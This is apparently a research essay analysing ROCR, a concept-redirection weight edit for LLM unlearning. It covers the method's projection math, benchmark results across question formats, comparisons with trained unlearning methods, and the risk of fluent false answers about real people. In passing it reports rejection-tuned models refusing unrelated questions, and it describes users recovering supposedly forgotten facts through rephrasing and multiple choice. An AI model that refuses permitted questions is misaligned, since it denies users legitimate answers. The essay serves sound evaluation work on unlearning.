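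This alone doesn't show that $P$ is useless, because the few dozen directions are the ones that the preserved keys use most, and they may account for a large part of each key's length. For stronger evidence, Yang and colleagues switched the projection off and kept the penalty on large weight changes at the same strength. Across most of the range of strengths they tried, edit success and specificity (how well answers outside the edit survive) were almost the same with and without $P$. Changing the strength of the penalty had a large effect.

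They also tried lower cutoffs, which make $P$ remove more directions. Specificity improved, but the edits succeeded much less often because the removed directions contained information the edits needed.

These tests used 1,000 successive fact edits, so it isn't clear how much they imply about one redirection. When there are many edits, the penalty keeps their weight changes from adding up to something very large. In a single edit with a penalty of strength $\lambda$, the target receives the share $s/(\lambda+s)$ of the shift and a bystander receives $k_f^\top Pk'/(\lambda+s)$. The ratio between them is

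$$\frac{k_f^\top P k'}{s}$$

and $\lambda$ has dropped out. A stronger penalty spares the bystander only by weakening the redirection in the same proportion. That could still be worthwhile if, say, 60% of the shift is enough to make the model answer as if King were Trump, while 10% changes nothing about Christie. But only $P$ can change the ratio itself. If $P$ does as little in ROCR as it did in these tests, what protects Christie is mostly that her key was already different from King's.

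The strength of the penalty is uncertain. ROCR's published formula sets it to 1, but Liu and colleagues use 10 and attribute that setting to AlphaEdit. If ROCR's implementation also uses 10, an edit with $s = 9$ would produce 47% of the intended shift instead of 90%.

### Keys that the Wikipedia sample doesn't cover

Even a perfect projection would protect only the sampled keys and any others made up of the same directions. Suresh and Hariharan (2026) stress in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* that the guarantee is local to this sample. Wikipedia has plenty of text about Agatha Christie but much less computer code or casual conversation, so keys from code or conversation may have components in directions that $P$ leaves open to edits.

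*Moir* (2026) shows how much the choice of text can matter. When AlphaEdit's statistics came from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, edits to Qwen3 reduced its scores to nearly zero on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HumanEval (programming tasks). With statistics from *Moir*'s own method, the scores stayed near those of the unedited model. Llama3 and OLMo2 were stable with either set of statistics. These experiments involved from a hundred to many thousands of fact edits, so a single redirection is unlikely to do as much damage. But the results suggest that a text sample good enough for Llama3 may be inadequate for another model.

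ROCR takes King's key from chat messages but builds $P$ from Wikipedia text. If the chat format gives all tokens a shared component that Wikipedia text lacks, $P$ would leave this component in King's key, and the edit would then affect every token of every chat.

For example, suppose King's projected key has a component of 2 that is specific to him and a component of 1 that comes from the chat format. Then $s = 5$, King gets 83% of the shift, and any other token with the same format component gets 17%, whatever the token is about. This is speculation, but it would be easy to check by measuring $k_f^\top Pk'$ for unrelated names in chat messages. Adding chats to the sample should fix the problem.

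### Concepts that resemble the target

If related concepts have similar keys, the overlap formula predicts more harm to other horror writers than to rivers or chemical elements. The replication by Suresh and Hariharan loosely fits this prediction. They made 2,000 fact edits to Llama3-8B with AlphaEdit. On CounterFact, which tests specificity with closely related subjects, the specificity score fell from 89.5% to 69.0%. On ZsRE, which tests it with unrelated facts, the score barely changed, from 31.9% to 32.9%.

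The comparison is rough because the two tests score answers differently, and the model did so badly on the ZsRE questions before editing that its score had less room to fall. Neither test measures how similar the keys were.

To protect a particular neighbour, a developer could add that neighbour's key to the preserved keys. In the worked example, protecting $(1,1,1)^\top$ as well as $(1,0,0)^\top$ leaves a single free direction, along $(0,1,-1)^\top$. The neighbour's shift drops from 40% to zero, while the target's drops only from 80% to 67%. But the shift of another bystander, with the key $(1,1,-1)^\top$, rises from 40% to 67%. The edit relies on some feature of King's key to separate him from everyone else, and the fewer directions it can use, the more it affects anyone else whose key has that feature.

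In practice, adding one key to 100,000 others barely changes the average that determines $P$, so the developer would have to give the neighbour's key extra weight or remove its direction separately.

### From one layer to the rest of the model

These formulas describe only the output of the edited matrix. If the overlap is exactly zero for every token in a text, that output doesn't change, and neither do the model's predictions. The effect of a small overlap is harder to predict because the later layers are nonlinear and attention can carry a change at one token to all the tokens after it. A 4% shift at layer 4 may fade in later layers, or it may change the model's answer.

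ROCR edits three layers, and a leak at layer 4 changes the bystanders' keys at layers 5 and 6. Those keys then differ from the unedited model's keys, which the developer used to build the projections at those layers.

The size of a weight change also doesn't reliably indicate its effect on the model's predictions. Yang and colleagues estimated how sensitive the predictions are to each weight in the edited matrices. The most sensitive 1% of the weights accounted for 16.8% of the total sensitivity in layer 4 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 52.6% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They replaced the projection with a penalty that is larger for changes to more sensitive weights. After 1,000 fact edits to the Llama model, specificity was 75.7% with this penalty, 73.3% with AlphaEdit, and 72.2% with a penalty that treats all weights alike. At least about 99.8% of the edits succeeded with each method.

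## How much of the target knowledge does the edit suppress?

On Llama3-8B-Instruct, ROCR cuts the probability of a correct answer about the target by 71% for direct questions, but only by 24% for multiple-choice questions. Both figures come from ORT (Out-of-Distribution Robustness Test), a benchmark that Ye and colleagues built to test whether a model still forgets when the form of the question changes.

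ORT covers 200 well-known people and asks about each of them in four formats:

- a direct question, such as one about Stephen King with the answer "author"
- a fill-in-the-blank question
- a multiple-choice question, which the model answers with a letter
- a direct question that the model has to answer one character at a time

The multiple-choice questions test the same knowledge as the fill-in-the-blank ones, and the spelled-out answers have the same content as the direct ones. Any difference in forgetting within each pair should therefore come from the format.

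The score is the joint probability that the model gives to the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$ of the correct answer after the prompt $x$:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

If the model gives the first token of a two-token answer a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.5, the score is 45%. A human marker would accept "He writes horror novels" as a description of King's profession, but a model that replies this way scores low because it gives little probability to the exact word "author". This is probably one reason why the unedited Llama3 scores only 46% on direct questions about famous people, and why the relative reductions are more informative than the raw scores.

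The main results average the first 100 people on the list. Ye and colleagues edited them one at a time, on Llama3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3.

### Why the trained methods depend on the format

Of the four trained methods compared with ROCR, rejection tuning and DPO learn from question-and-answer pairs, while gradient ascent and NPO learn from running text about the person. NPO is generally more stable than gradient ascent because its objective is bounded.

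On Llama3, rejection tuning cut the correct answer's probability by 58% on direct questions, which look like the tuning data. The cut was 34% on fill-in-the-blank questions, 19% on spelled-out answers, and just under 6% on multiple choice. DPO had a similar pattern, with cuts of 49% on direct questions and 4% on multiple choice. So a model that answers "I don't know" when asked for King's birth year may still pick 1947 from a list.

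These models seem to learn, in part, to refuse direct questions in general. After rejection tuning, the probability of correct answers to direct questions about people who were not targets also fell by 48%, and Ye and colleagues saw the model refuse some questions unrelated to the target.

Gradient ascent and NPO have a different weakness. They did about equally well on direct and fill-in-the-blank questions, with cuts of 42% to 53% on Llama3, but the cuts were only about 20% on multiple choice, and 15% and 17% on spelled-out answers. Ye and colleagues attribute this to which tokens the training suppresses. Making "1947" unlikely in texts about King doesn't affect the letter A that stands for 1947 in a multiple-choice question, or the separate characters of a spelled-out answer.

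The tests assume an unsophisticated attacker who can only send the model ordinary questions and vary their format, without optimising the wording by computer.

### ROCR's results

ROCR doesn't train on questions or answers, so it can't overfit to their format. The table shows the average probability of the correct answer before and after the edit, and the best result among the four trained methods.

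| Model and format | Before | After ROCR | Reduction | Largest reduction by a trained method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3, direct question | 46.06% | 13.14% | 71% | 58% (rejection tuning) |
| Llama3, fill-in-the-blank | 77.46% | 31.28% | 60% | 53% (NPO) |
| Llama3, multiple choice | 71.48% | 53.97% | 24% | 20% (gradient ascent) |
| Llama3, spelled-out answer | 42.48% | 30.28% | 29% | 19% (rejection tuning) |
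| Mistral, direct question | 64.03% | 26.26% | 59% | 53% (NPO) |
| Mistral, fill-in-the-blank | 73.53% | 40.52% | 45% | 55% (NPO) |
| Mistral, multiple choice | 68.19% | 55.46% | 19% | 11% (rejection tuning) |
| Mistral, spelled-out answer | 27.38% | 21.30% | 22% | 80% (NPO) |

ROCR suppresses more than every trained method in six of the eight rows, which is good evidence that it beats these four methods on this benchmark. It is weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's title that unlearning should be, and with ROCR largely is, independent of form. Ye and colleagues write that the reduction should ideally be substantial and consistent across all formats. On Llama3, ROCR's largest reduction (71%) is 2.9 times its smallest (24%), compared with ratios of 3.1 for NPO and 3.3 for gradient ascent. ROCR suppresses more in every format on this model, but about as unevenly as the methods that train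 on running text.

The evidence for ROCR is stronger on Mistral, where its largest reduction is 3.2 times its smallest, compared with 4.7 times for DPO, 18 for gradient ascent and 23 for NPO. Rejection tuning slightly raised the probability of correct spelled-out answers.

### How can a redirected concept depend on the format?

It's a bit puzzling that the format matters at all. Attention covers only the current and earlier tokens, so text after King's name can't change his key or how far the edit shifts his hidden state. The answer options usually come after the name, so adding them leaves the shift unchanged. In that case, the differences between formats must arise later, when the model turns the shifted hidden state into an answer.

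One explanation for the multiple-choice result is that a faint trace of the old knowledge is more likely to produce the right answer when there are few alternatives. Suppose that after the edit the right answer still has a weight of 4, while every wrong answer has a weight of 1. If the right answer competes with nine wrong ones in a fill-in-the-blank question, its probability is 4/13, or 31%. If the question lists only three wrong options, its probability is 4/7, or 57%. These weights are invented, but an incomplete redirection would plausibly leave a trace of this kind.

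So multiple-choice scores need to be compared with chance, which depends on the number of options. Ye and colleagues mention labels such as A and B but don't give the number. With four options, a model that knew nothing and always answered with one of the letters would be right 25% of the time on average. Llama3's lead over chance would then have fallen from 46 percentage points to 29, a loss of 38%, and Mistral's from 43 to 30, a loss of 29%. These losses are larger than the 24% and 19% in the table, but most of the recognisable knowledge would remain.

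With two options, chance would be 50%, and the edited Llama3 would be only 4 points above it, so the edit would have removed about 82% of the model's lead over chance. This reading makes ROCR look much more effective, but it doesn't fit the rest of the data well. On people who are not targets, the unedited Llama3 gives the correct fill-in-the-blank answer a probability of 81% and the correct letter only 61%. It would be odd for a model that produces the right answer so reliably to do only slightly better than chance when choosing between that answer and a single wrong one.

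Chance is also a lenient standard for redirection. If a model really takes King for Trump and one of the options is "politician", it should choose that option rather than guess at random, which would push its accuracy below chance. Some questions have no option that fits Trump, but 54% is still far above what successful redirection should produce.

The spelled-out answers are stronger evidence that the edit's effect depends on the answer format. Before the edit, Llama3 gave the correct answer almost the same probability whether it wrote the answer normally (46.06%) or spelled it (42.48%). After the edit, the probabilities fell to 13.14% and 30.28%, so the model was more than twice as likely to give the right answer when it had to spell it. The number of alternatives can't explain this gap, because the model is free to spell any word. The predictability of later letters can't explain it either,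 because the joint probability of all the letters is never higher than the probability of the first. If the instruction to spell comes before the name, it might change the key and so weaken the edit, but if it comes after the name, the cause must be in the later layers.

### When a method suppresses more because it breaks more

On Mistral, three trained methods suppress spelled-out answers far more than ROCR does. NPO cuts their probability by 80%, gradient ascent by 55% and DPO by 51%, compared with 22% for ROCR. But the three trained methods also cut the probability of correct spelled-out answers about people who were not targets, by 72%, 42% and 45% respectively. Mistral was not good at spelling its answers even before the training, which seems to have damaged its general ability to do so. That damage would make the model fail on questions about King even if it kept all its knowledge of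 him.

We can roughly correct for this by dividing the share of the probability that survives for the target by the share that survives for other people. After NPO, 20% survives for the target and 28% for other people, a ratio of 72%, so the reduction specific to the target is 28%. The same calculation gives 25% for ROCR, 23% for gradient ascent and 11% for DPO. The correction therefore reduces NPO's apparently large lead to three points.

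On Mistral's fill-in-the-blank questions, the correction lowers NPO's reduction from 55% to 34% and ROCR's from 45% to 41%, which puts ROCR ahead. On Llama3's direct questions, it lowers rejection tuning's reduction from 58% to 19% and hardly changes ROCR's. After the correction, ROCR leads in seven of the table's eight rows.

The correction assumes that general damage affects targets and other people equally, which is surely not quite right. It also doesn't adjust for the settings of the trained methods. A higher learning rate tends to cause more forgetting but also more damage, so other settings would change the balance between the two for each trained method. Still, the uncorrected numbers overstate how much target knowledge is suppressed by any method that makes the model worse at everything, and ROCR causes less of this general damage than the other methods.

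### What multiple-choice scores miss

ROCR looks weakest on multiple choice, so it matters how far that format can be trusted. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) compared twelve unlearning methods, not including ROCR, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The knowledge to remove was the biosecurity part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous topics. Fan and colleagues also asked for free-form answers and used a language-inference model to measure how often a reply implied the correct answer.

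The most relevant of the twelve methods is RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). It trains the model to move its hidden states on the unwanted texts toward a random vector, so it is loosely related to redirection. RMU and NPO looked equally successful on multiple choice, with accuracies of 27% and 28%, where guessing would give 25%. But RMU's free answers implied the correct answer 16% of the time and NPO's 2%, compared with 70% for the unedited model. The rate for the worst of the twelve methods on this test was 38%. Using a larger inference model or GPT-4o-mini as the judge gave the same broad pattern.

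NPO's 2% is due in large part to broken text, so it doesn't show that NPO removes knowledge that RMU leaves behind. For one question about RNA viruses, the NPO model chose a wrong letter and then, in its free answer, repeated a meaningless string. The RMU model's free answer to that question was no better, though Fan and colleagues treat the question as a single illustration. NPO had pushed the scores of all four letters down to similarly low values, whereas RMU kept a pattern of scores close to the original model's and mainly changed how the options ranked. When Fan and colleagues repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B, the two methods again had similar multiple-choice scores, but the RMU model solved 90% of a set of school mathematics problems and the NPO model solved none.

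Multiple-choice tests can therefore miss knowledge that comes out in free answers, and they can also make a broken model look like one that has forgotten. ROCR shows the opposite pattern from RMU, with correct answers that become unlikely in the open formats but remain fairly likely when the options are letters. Its multiple-choice result is hard to dismiss as an artefact of the test, since the format's known faults would mostly exaggerate forgetting.

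The open formats in ORT measure the probability of one wording, not the text the model writes, so an edit that made the model say "novelist" instead of "author" would count as forgetting. Grading free answers with a judge would avoid this. The problem probably accounts for only a small part of ROCR's 71%, but measuring how small would require a judge.

A low score also doesn't show how the model behaves. In *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026), Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez compared four reward rules for training Qwen2.5 models, through reinforcement learning, to forget people from RWKU, the dataset of famous people on which Ye and colleagues based their tests. At 3 billion parameters, rewarding the absence of certain words lowered the benchmark's forget score by 0.32, and rewarding refusals lowered it by 0.26. A separate check of the answers ranked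 the two models in the opposite order. For the median target, the model trained to avoid certain words still gave away information in about a third of its answers. The model trained to refuse gave away none, but only about 7% of its answers said anything useful about the broader topic.

### Asking the same thing in other words

Testing each fact with only one question can also overstate how much a model has forgotten, because the model may still answer a paraphrase correctly. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed on every one of several paraphrases, both with and without unrelated example questions before them. On RWKU, they used nine paraphrases per question and a language model as judge. Under this stricter rule, the share of facts counted as still known rose by 17% for the unedited model and by 6% to 28% for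 models after unlearning.

Rejection tuning did especially badly. Phi-3 Mini could answer 78.6% of the direct questions under at least one phrasing before the tuning, and 74.8% after it. Ye and colleagues measured a 58% reduction for the same kind of method on Llama3. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Singh and colleagues removed knowledge of ten people at once from a smaller model. But a method that looks quite effective on one phrasing can apparently do almost nothing if the user can try ten.

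The published averages don't show how well ROCR would hold up against repeated questions, because an average probability of 13% for the correct answer can come about in different ways. If every correct answer has a probability of 13% and a user asks in ten different ways, the correct answer would appear at least once in about 76% of cases, assuming the model samples its replies in proportion to their probabilities and the results are independent. The user would still have to work out which reply was correct. If instead 13% of the facts are completely intact and the rest are gone, asking again wouldn't help, but the intact facts would never have been hidden at all.

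ROCR has one advantage here: its edit responds to the name rather than the wording of the question, so a paraphrase that keeps the name still triggers it. It is therefore reasonable to expect a smaller jump under the stricter rule than for rejection tuning, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### What the tests cover

Stronger methods exist than the four rivals in ORT. One is Singh and colleagues' own method, JensUn, which trains the model toward a fixed refusal, using a loss that limits how sharply training can change the model. Under the strict rule, JensUn left 6.1% of the direct questions answerable, compared with 50.4% for NPO and 42.0% for DPO. Correct answers to direct questions about other people fell from 60.8% to 42.4%, a large drop, but NPO and DPO did worse on that too. ROCR's lead over NPO and DPO therefore doesn't imply a lead over the best training-based methods, and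 there seems to be no published comparison between ROCR and JensUn.

As of October 2026, no one outside the original team appears to have published a run of ROCR. Its suppression results all come from one paper, which tested two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on a benchmark by the same researchers. The results are averages over people, and the paper doesn't report how much they vary from person to person. The edit probably works better on some targets than on others, so a developer who wants to remove knowledge of one person can't assume a 71% reduction for that person.

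The largest gap is in the kind of knowledge. All of ORT's targets are people, and a famous person is nearly ideal for ROCR because the name picks out the concept and appears in almost every question about the person. Hazardous knowledge is often a procedure or a set of related facts. The WMDP question about RNA viruses, for example, asks what risk comes with obtaining virions (complete virus particles) during genome synthesis, and no word in it identifies the hazardous knowledge as "Stephen King" identifies the person. A developer could redirect "virions" to something harmless, but this would also disturb answers to ordinary virology questions, and a user could avoid the word.

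*GROM* (2026) also computes a closed-form weight edit without gradients, but it works from examples of text to forget and text to keep instead of a name. One version lowers the scores of words distinctive of the unwanted text. For multiple-choice tests such as WMDP, *GROM* uses a version that corrupts the hidden representation instead. ROCR also changes the hidden representation, so in principle someone could try it on WMDP, but they would first have to decide which words' keys to edit.

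## What does the edited model say instead, and is it natural and true?

After Ye and colleagues redirected Stephen King to Donald Trump, Llama3-8B-Instruct named *The Art of the Deal* as King's first novel. This counts as a success on the forgetting scores because the correct answer, *Carrie*, became less likely. A string of random symbols would also count as a success. Someone has to read the answers to judge how good the replacement is, and the ROCR paper prints 16 of them, all about King.

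### Sample answers about King

Nine of the answers come from asking three edited models the same three questions. The destinations were Trump, the Apple executive Tim Cook and the video game Minecraft.

| Question about King | Correct answer | Redirected to Trump | Redirected to Cook | Redirected to Minecraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | author | businessman, television personality, 45th US president | business executive, industrial designer, CEO of Apple | physicist |
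| First published novel | *Carrie* | *The Art of the Deal*, "a non-fiction book" | none, since "Stephen Cook is not a novelist" | *Minecraft: The Island* |
| Where his family settled when he was 11 | Durham | Queens, New York City | Ithaca, New York | Sweden |

None of these answers is true of King, and only some are true of the destination. *The Art of the Deal* (1987) was Trump's first book, but it isn't a novel. Trump's family lived in Queens, but they already lived there when he was born. Cook ran Apple when the ROCR paper appeared and hasn't published a novel, but he trained as an industrial engineer, not a designer, and grew up in Alabama. *Minecraft: The Island* is a real novel set in the game. The game comes from Sweden, but it has no family that could have settled there.

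Many of these errors seem to occur because the edit replaces King with Trump, but the rest of the question still describes King. The question presupposes a first novel or a move at age 11, and since neither fits Trump, the model produces something close.

Ten of the 16 answers come from the model that redirects King to Trump, and about half of them would be right if the question were about Trump. When Ye and colleagues asked for the first name of King's father, the model answered "Fred", the name of Trump's father. When a self-described horror enthusiast asked which book made King famous, the model denied that he was a horror author and called him a businessman and politician.

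Asked in another prompt to complete the phrase that King is often called the "King of" something, the edited model answered "REAL ESTATE" instead of "Horror". Ye and colleagues treat this as a creative reinterpretation and as evidence that the edit works at the level of concepts. The answer does suggest that the edit brings in Trump's attributes even where no stock phrase about him exists. But the unedited model might complete the same phrase about Trump in the same way, which would be easy to check, and then the edit would only have swapped the subject.

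Ye and colleagues write that answers consistently take on attributes of the destination, even when it is a different kind of thing from the target. "Physicist" fits this less well, since Minecraft has no obvious link to physicists. The prompt gave a full name and a birth date and called the person an American, so the model had to supply an occupation, which a video game doesn't have. Perhaps the edit left the first name "Stephen" intact and the model associated it with Stephen Hawking, but this is a guess.

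None of the 16 answers reveals the correct one. This looks better than the benchmark results, in which the same edited model still gave the correct answer to fill-in-the-blank questions an average probability of 31%. The edit may work unusually well on King, or the choice of questions may favour it. Ye and colleagues fixed the random seed but chose the questions themselves, some of them for being "creative". They report no human ratings of the answers.

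### Popular destinations suppress best

Ye and colleagues compared six destinations on ORT. Four were people: Trump, Cook, the Japanese novelist Haruki Murakami and Augustin Chaho, an obscure 19th-century Basque writer. The other two were Minecraft and the avocado. Among the people, those with more Wikipedia page views suppressed the target better, in almost strict order. Minecraft also did well, although destinations of a different kind were slightly worse overall. The published charts don't include the values, so it's hard to say how large the differences are.

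Ye and colleagues suggest that the model stores more information about popular people, so recalling them overwrites more of what it has stored about the target. This fits a partial shift, because if an edit moves King only halfway to the destination, his old attributes and the new ones both influence the answer. A hidden state full of facts about Trump can influence the answer to almost any question, while Chaho's may contain little more than that he is a person.

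But with only four people, the expected order would appear by chance once in 24 tries even if popularity had no effect, and the four question formats aren't independent tests. The people also differ in ways other than fame. If the edit redirects King to Murakami, "author" is still the correct answer to a question about his occupation, so the forgetting score hardly falls even if the redirection is perfect. Trump has had an unusual career and shares fewer facts with most other people.

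The paper's practical advice is to choose a popular concept of the same kind as the target. This makes sense if the only aim is to lower the probability of the correct answer.

### Noise and refusals as destinations

The destination $h_t$ doesn't have to come from a concept. Ye and colleagues tried two alternatives.

For the noise variant, they draw a vector $z$ of random numbers from a normal distribution and scale it to the length of the target's hidden state:

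$$h_t = \frac{\|h_f\|}{\|z\|}\,z$$

A random vector of this kind is very unlikely to resemble any concept by accident. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, prove a bound on this. In $d$ dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random vector and a fixed concept direction stays within $\pm\epsilon$ with a probability of at least

$$1 - 2\exp\left(-\frac{(d-1)\,\epsilon^2}{2}\right)$$

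provided $\epsilon$ isn't extremely small. Hidden states in Llama3-8B have 4,096 entries, so the similarity stays within $\pm 0.05$ at least 98.8% of the time.

Redirecting the target to noise suppressed it slightly less well than redirecting it to Trump. Ye and colleagues suggest that a real destination both blocks the old knowledge and gives the model something else to say. If an edit makes only half of the intended shift toward noise, the result still has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with King's original hidden state, and the noise component contains nothing that could compete as an answer.

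The refusal variant of ROCR searches for a vector that makes the model decline to answer. It sets $h_t = h_f + \delta$ and runs 25 steps of gradient descent on $\delta$ to make "Unfortunately I can't" as likely as possible across a set of prompts about the target. The weights stay fixed during the search, as in ROME, but this variant loses some of ROCR's simplicity because it requires prompts and an optimiser.

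The refusal vector suppressed the target better than the standard edit on some formats, but its performance varied more between formats and was best on direct questions. ROCR was supposed to fix this inconsistency. Rejection tuning showed the same pattern, probably for a similar reason.

The standard edit was the most stable of the three and changed answers about other people the least. Ye and colleagues think this is because its target is a state that the model produces naturally. The refusal vector may be far from any state the model normally produces, since the only requirement in the search is that the vector produce a refusal.

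### Fluent, relevant, true and discreet

A "natural" answer can be fluent, relevant to the question, or both, and it may still be false or reveal the target. Ye and colleagues asked which pseudonym Stephen King has published under. Models edited with each of the four trained methods still gave the correct answer, Richard Bachman, which is fluent, relevant and true but reveals the target. The model edited with ROCR answered "Donald J. Trump," which is fluent, has the right form for the question and reveals nothing about King, but is false. "I don't know" would be fluent and relevant and would reveal nothing. It would also be true, unless a model with hidden knowledge of Bachman counts as knowing the answer. On another question, the NPO model repeated "1. 1. 1.", which hides the target but is not fluent, relevant or true.

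The only fluency score in the ROCR paper covers a small part of this. It measures how varied the two-word and three-word sequences in a text are. If $f_n(g)$ is the share of all $n$-word sequences that are the sequence $g$, the entropy is

$$H_n = -\sum_g f_n(g)\,\log_2 f_n(g)$$

and the score is the average of $H_2$ and $H_3$. A text that repeats one word forever scores zero. "Stephen King was born in Portland" has five different pairs and four different triples, so it scores $(\log_2 5 + \log_2 4)/2$, or about 2.16. "Stephen King was born in Queens" gets exactly the same score, and so does any scrambling of the same words. "I don't know" scores only 0.5 because it is short.

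Ye and colleagues computed this score on general prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions. ROCR scored highest among the unlearning methods and almost the same as the unedited model. This is decent evidence that the edit doesn't make the model repeat itself in ordinary use, where most prompts have nothing to do with the target. It isn't evidence about the replies to questions on King, though Ye and colleagues cite it when they call the outputs of edited models "highly fluent and natural".

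The paper also reports scores on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, but these don't cover the replacement answers either. A model could keep its score even if everything it said about King was false.

### Judging the text that replaces the knowledge

Other researchers have measured fluency on the removed topic itself. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, call this property seamlessness. Their method, ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), trains a model to write about the unwanted topic as a novice would. It compares how likely each next word is after a prefix that announces an expert and after one that announces a novice:

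$$P_{\text{erased}}(x) \propto P(x)\left(\frac{P(x \mid \text{novice})}{P(x \mid \text{expert})}\right)^{\eta}$$

Suppose the model must choose between a technical term and a vague word, and normally gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%. After the expert prefix these become 80% and 20%, and after the novice prefix 20% and 80%. With $\eta = 1$, the technical term gets a weight of $0.6 \times 0.25 = 0.15$ and the vague word gets $0.4 \times 4 = 1.6$. Normalizing these weights lowers the term's probability from 60% to about 9%, and training moves the model toward the new probabilities. ELM aims to keep the model on the same topic but with less expertise, whereas ROCR gives it a different topic.

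Gandikota and colleagues measured seamlessness by giving the edited model questions from WMDP, letting it write up to 500 tokens, and using an unedited model to compute the perplexity of the text. Perplexity is low when the unedited model assigns each token a high probability. If it gave every token a probability of one in six, the perplexity would be 6. Zephyr-7B's text had a perplexity of 6.0 before unlearning, 10.9 after ELM and 24.8 after RMU, the trained method that pushes hidden states toward a random vector. So ELM's text looked much more like normal writing than RMU's.

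Repetitive text can have low perplexity even when it is unnatural, because it is easy to predict. On Llama3-8B, text about the removed topic had a perplexity of 9.1 from the original model, 4.5 after ELM and 4.1 after RMU. The edited models more likely became repetitive than more natural. One variant of ELM on Zephyr-7B, trained with random targets, had a perplexity of 9.54, better than the full method's 11.0, but its published example was a numbered repetition of the meaningless word "crefactor". Word-sequence entropy might miss this too, since the changing numbers make most of the word pairs different.

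Even with the full method, the edited model often produces fluent text that makes little sense. It answered a question about two families of viruses with "Maybe alphaviruses are alpha dominant" and went on to call vaccine development crucial. It responded to an adversarial prompt about biological weapons by describing a Japanese band. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that the text sometimes lacks coherence.

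*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) finds features that are active on the unwanted texts and trains the model to suppress them. The researchers instead used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to score the edited model's text from 0 to 2 for fluency and, separately, for whether it stayed on the topic of the prompt. The 100 prompts in each domain included general concepts such as genetics and more sensitive ones such as infection.

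| Llama-3.1-8B, biosecurity | Fluency (0 to 2) | On topic (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.24 | 1.77 |
| ELM | 0.25 | 1.24 |
| RMU | 0.56 | 1.58 |
| CRISP | 0.77 | 1.58 |

ELM does worst here, although it did well on its own measure. In one example, the ELM-edited model continued a harmless sentence about viral replication with "blah blah blah" and announced a change of topic. Another model would find this continuation easy to predict, but few people would call it natural.

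The comparison isn't entirely fair to ELM, since a competing team ran it and chose each method's settings based on forgetting and retained knowledge, without considering fluency. ELM also did far better on cybersecurity, with a fluency score of 0.99 compared with 1.27 for the original model. Still, separate scores for fluency and topic are better than a single number, and would be simple to apply to ROCR's answers about its targets. If King were redirected to Trump, the answers would probably score well on fluency, but their topic score would depend on whether the judge counts an answer about Trump as being on the topic of King.

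Neither ELM's measure nor CRISP's checks whether the text is true. Checking open-ended writing about a whole subject would take more work than checking whether King was born in Portland. A truth score would be feasible for ROCR, because its targets are well-known people whose basic facts are easy to look up.

### Is a false answer a success?

Ye and colleagues think an ideally unlearned model should either refuse or give irrelevant content, as long as the correct answer becomes much less likely. A fluent answer about Trump is a success by this standard, and they present it as an advantage over trained methods that leak the answer or produce broken text.

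Maccoby and Wang (2026), in *REDaCT*, treat the same kind of answer as a failure. They study models that write out their reasoning before answering, and they sort every reply that doesn't leak the target knowledge into one of three categories:

- hallucination, if the reply contains invented content that doesn't match the truth
- coherent refusal, if it clearly communicates that the model doesn't know
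- collapse, if the text is incoherent

Only coherent refusal counts as a good result. A model that redirected King to Trump perfectly would get the worst possible hallucination rate, 100%.

Their own method, REDaCT, leaves the weights unchanged. A classifier checks the reasoning for leaks sentence by sentence. When it finds one, the system cuts the text off just before that sentence and inserts a learned vector that leads the model to a refusal. They tested it on an 8-billion-parameter model that had learned biographies of fictional authors. The table shows how the model replied to questions about the forget set when it contained 10% of those authors. The published rates for the three categories exclude replies that leak, so the table gives them as shares of all replies.

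| Method | Leak | Hallucination | Refusal | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 81.0% | 18.0% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Training on "I don't know" answers | 83.5% | 6.5% | 7.0% | 3.0% |
| R²MU, a version of RMU for reasoning models | 0% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 99.3% |
| REDaCT | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The second row helps explain the appeal of substitute answers. A model trained to admit ignorance did so only 7% of the time, and most of its replies still leaked what it was supposed to forget. When it had to forget only 1% of the authors, it admitted ignorance about half the time. If that behavior is so hard to train into the weights, a developer may settle for an answer that is at least harmless.

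REDaCT shows that reliable refusals are possible, but like steering, it needs extra code at run time, which anyone who downloads the weights can leave out. On indirect questions that the classifier hadn't seen in training, between 92.9% and 100% of the replies were coherent refusals, depending on the size of the forget set. A language model judged the replies, and the tests used fictional authors with similar biographies, so it's unclear how well the method would work for real people with many facts spread across the internet.

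"I don't know" and "Donald J. Trump" both protect the target, so the choice between them depends mostly on how the answer affects the person who asked. After a refusal they can look elsewhere, but a fluent false answer may lead them to stop looking, especially if they asked because they didn't know. An attacker can tell from a refusal that the topic is restricted, which is a reason to prefer substitution. But anyone who reads a blended name like "Stephen Trump" can also see that something is wrong with the model and can guess which concept the edit redirects to.

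For dangerous knowledge, a false answer might be less harmful than a true one, but this depends on which concept the edit redirects to. If a developer redirected the concept of a poison to that of a vitamin, the model might describe the poison as safe to swallow.

### False claims about real people

Every successful answer in the King example is a false claim about a living person. These claims do little harm because hardly anyone will believe that King was president. But a private citizen might ask a developer to remove her address from a model. If the developer chose another ordinary person as the destination, the model could attribute that person's employer, town or criminal record to her, and a reader would have no reason to doubt it.

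Maccoby and Wang mention privacy law as a reason for unlearning. The European Union's data protection regulation gives people a right to erasure in some circumstances, but it also requires personal data to be accurate. An edit that replaces private facts with false ones could help meet the erasure requirement but violate the accuracy requirement.

The false claims can also be about the destination. If the model answers that Trump is a novelist's pseudonym, it makes a false claim about Trump as well as King. The blended names can also affect people who have nothing to do with the edit. After the redirection to Tim Cook, the model stated that the CEO of Apple is "Stephen Cook", which is the name of a computer scientist who won the Turing Award.

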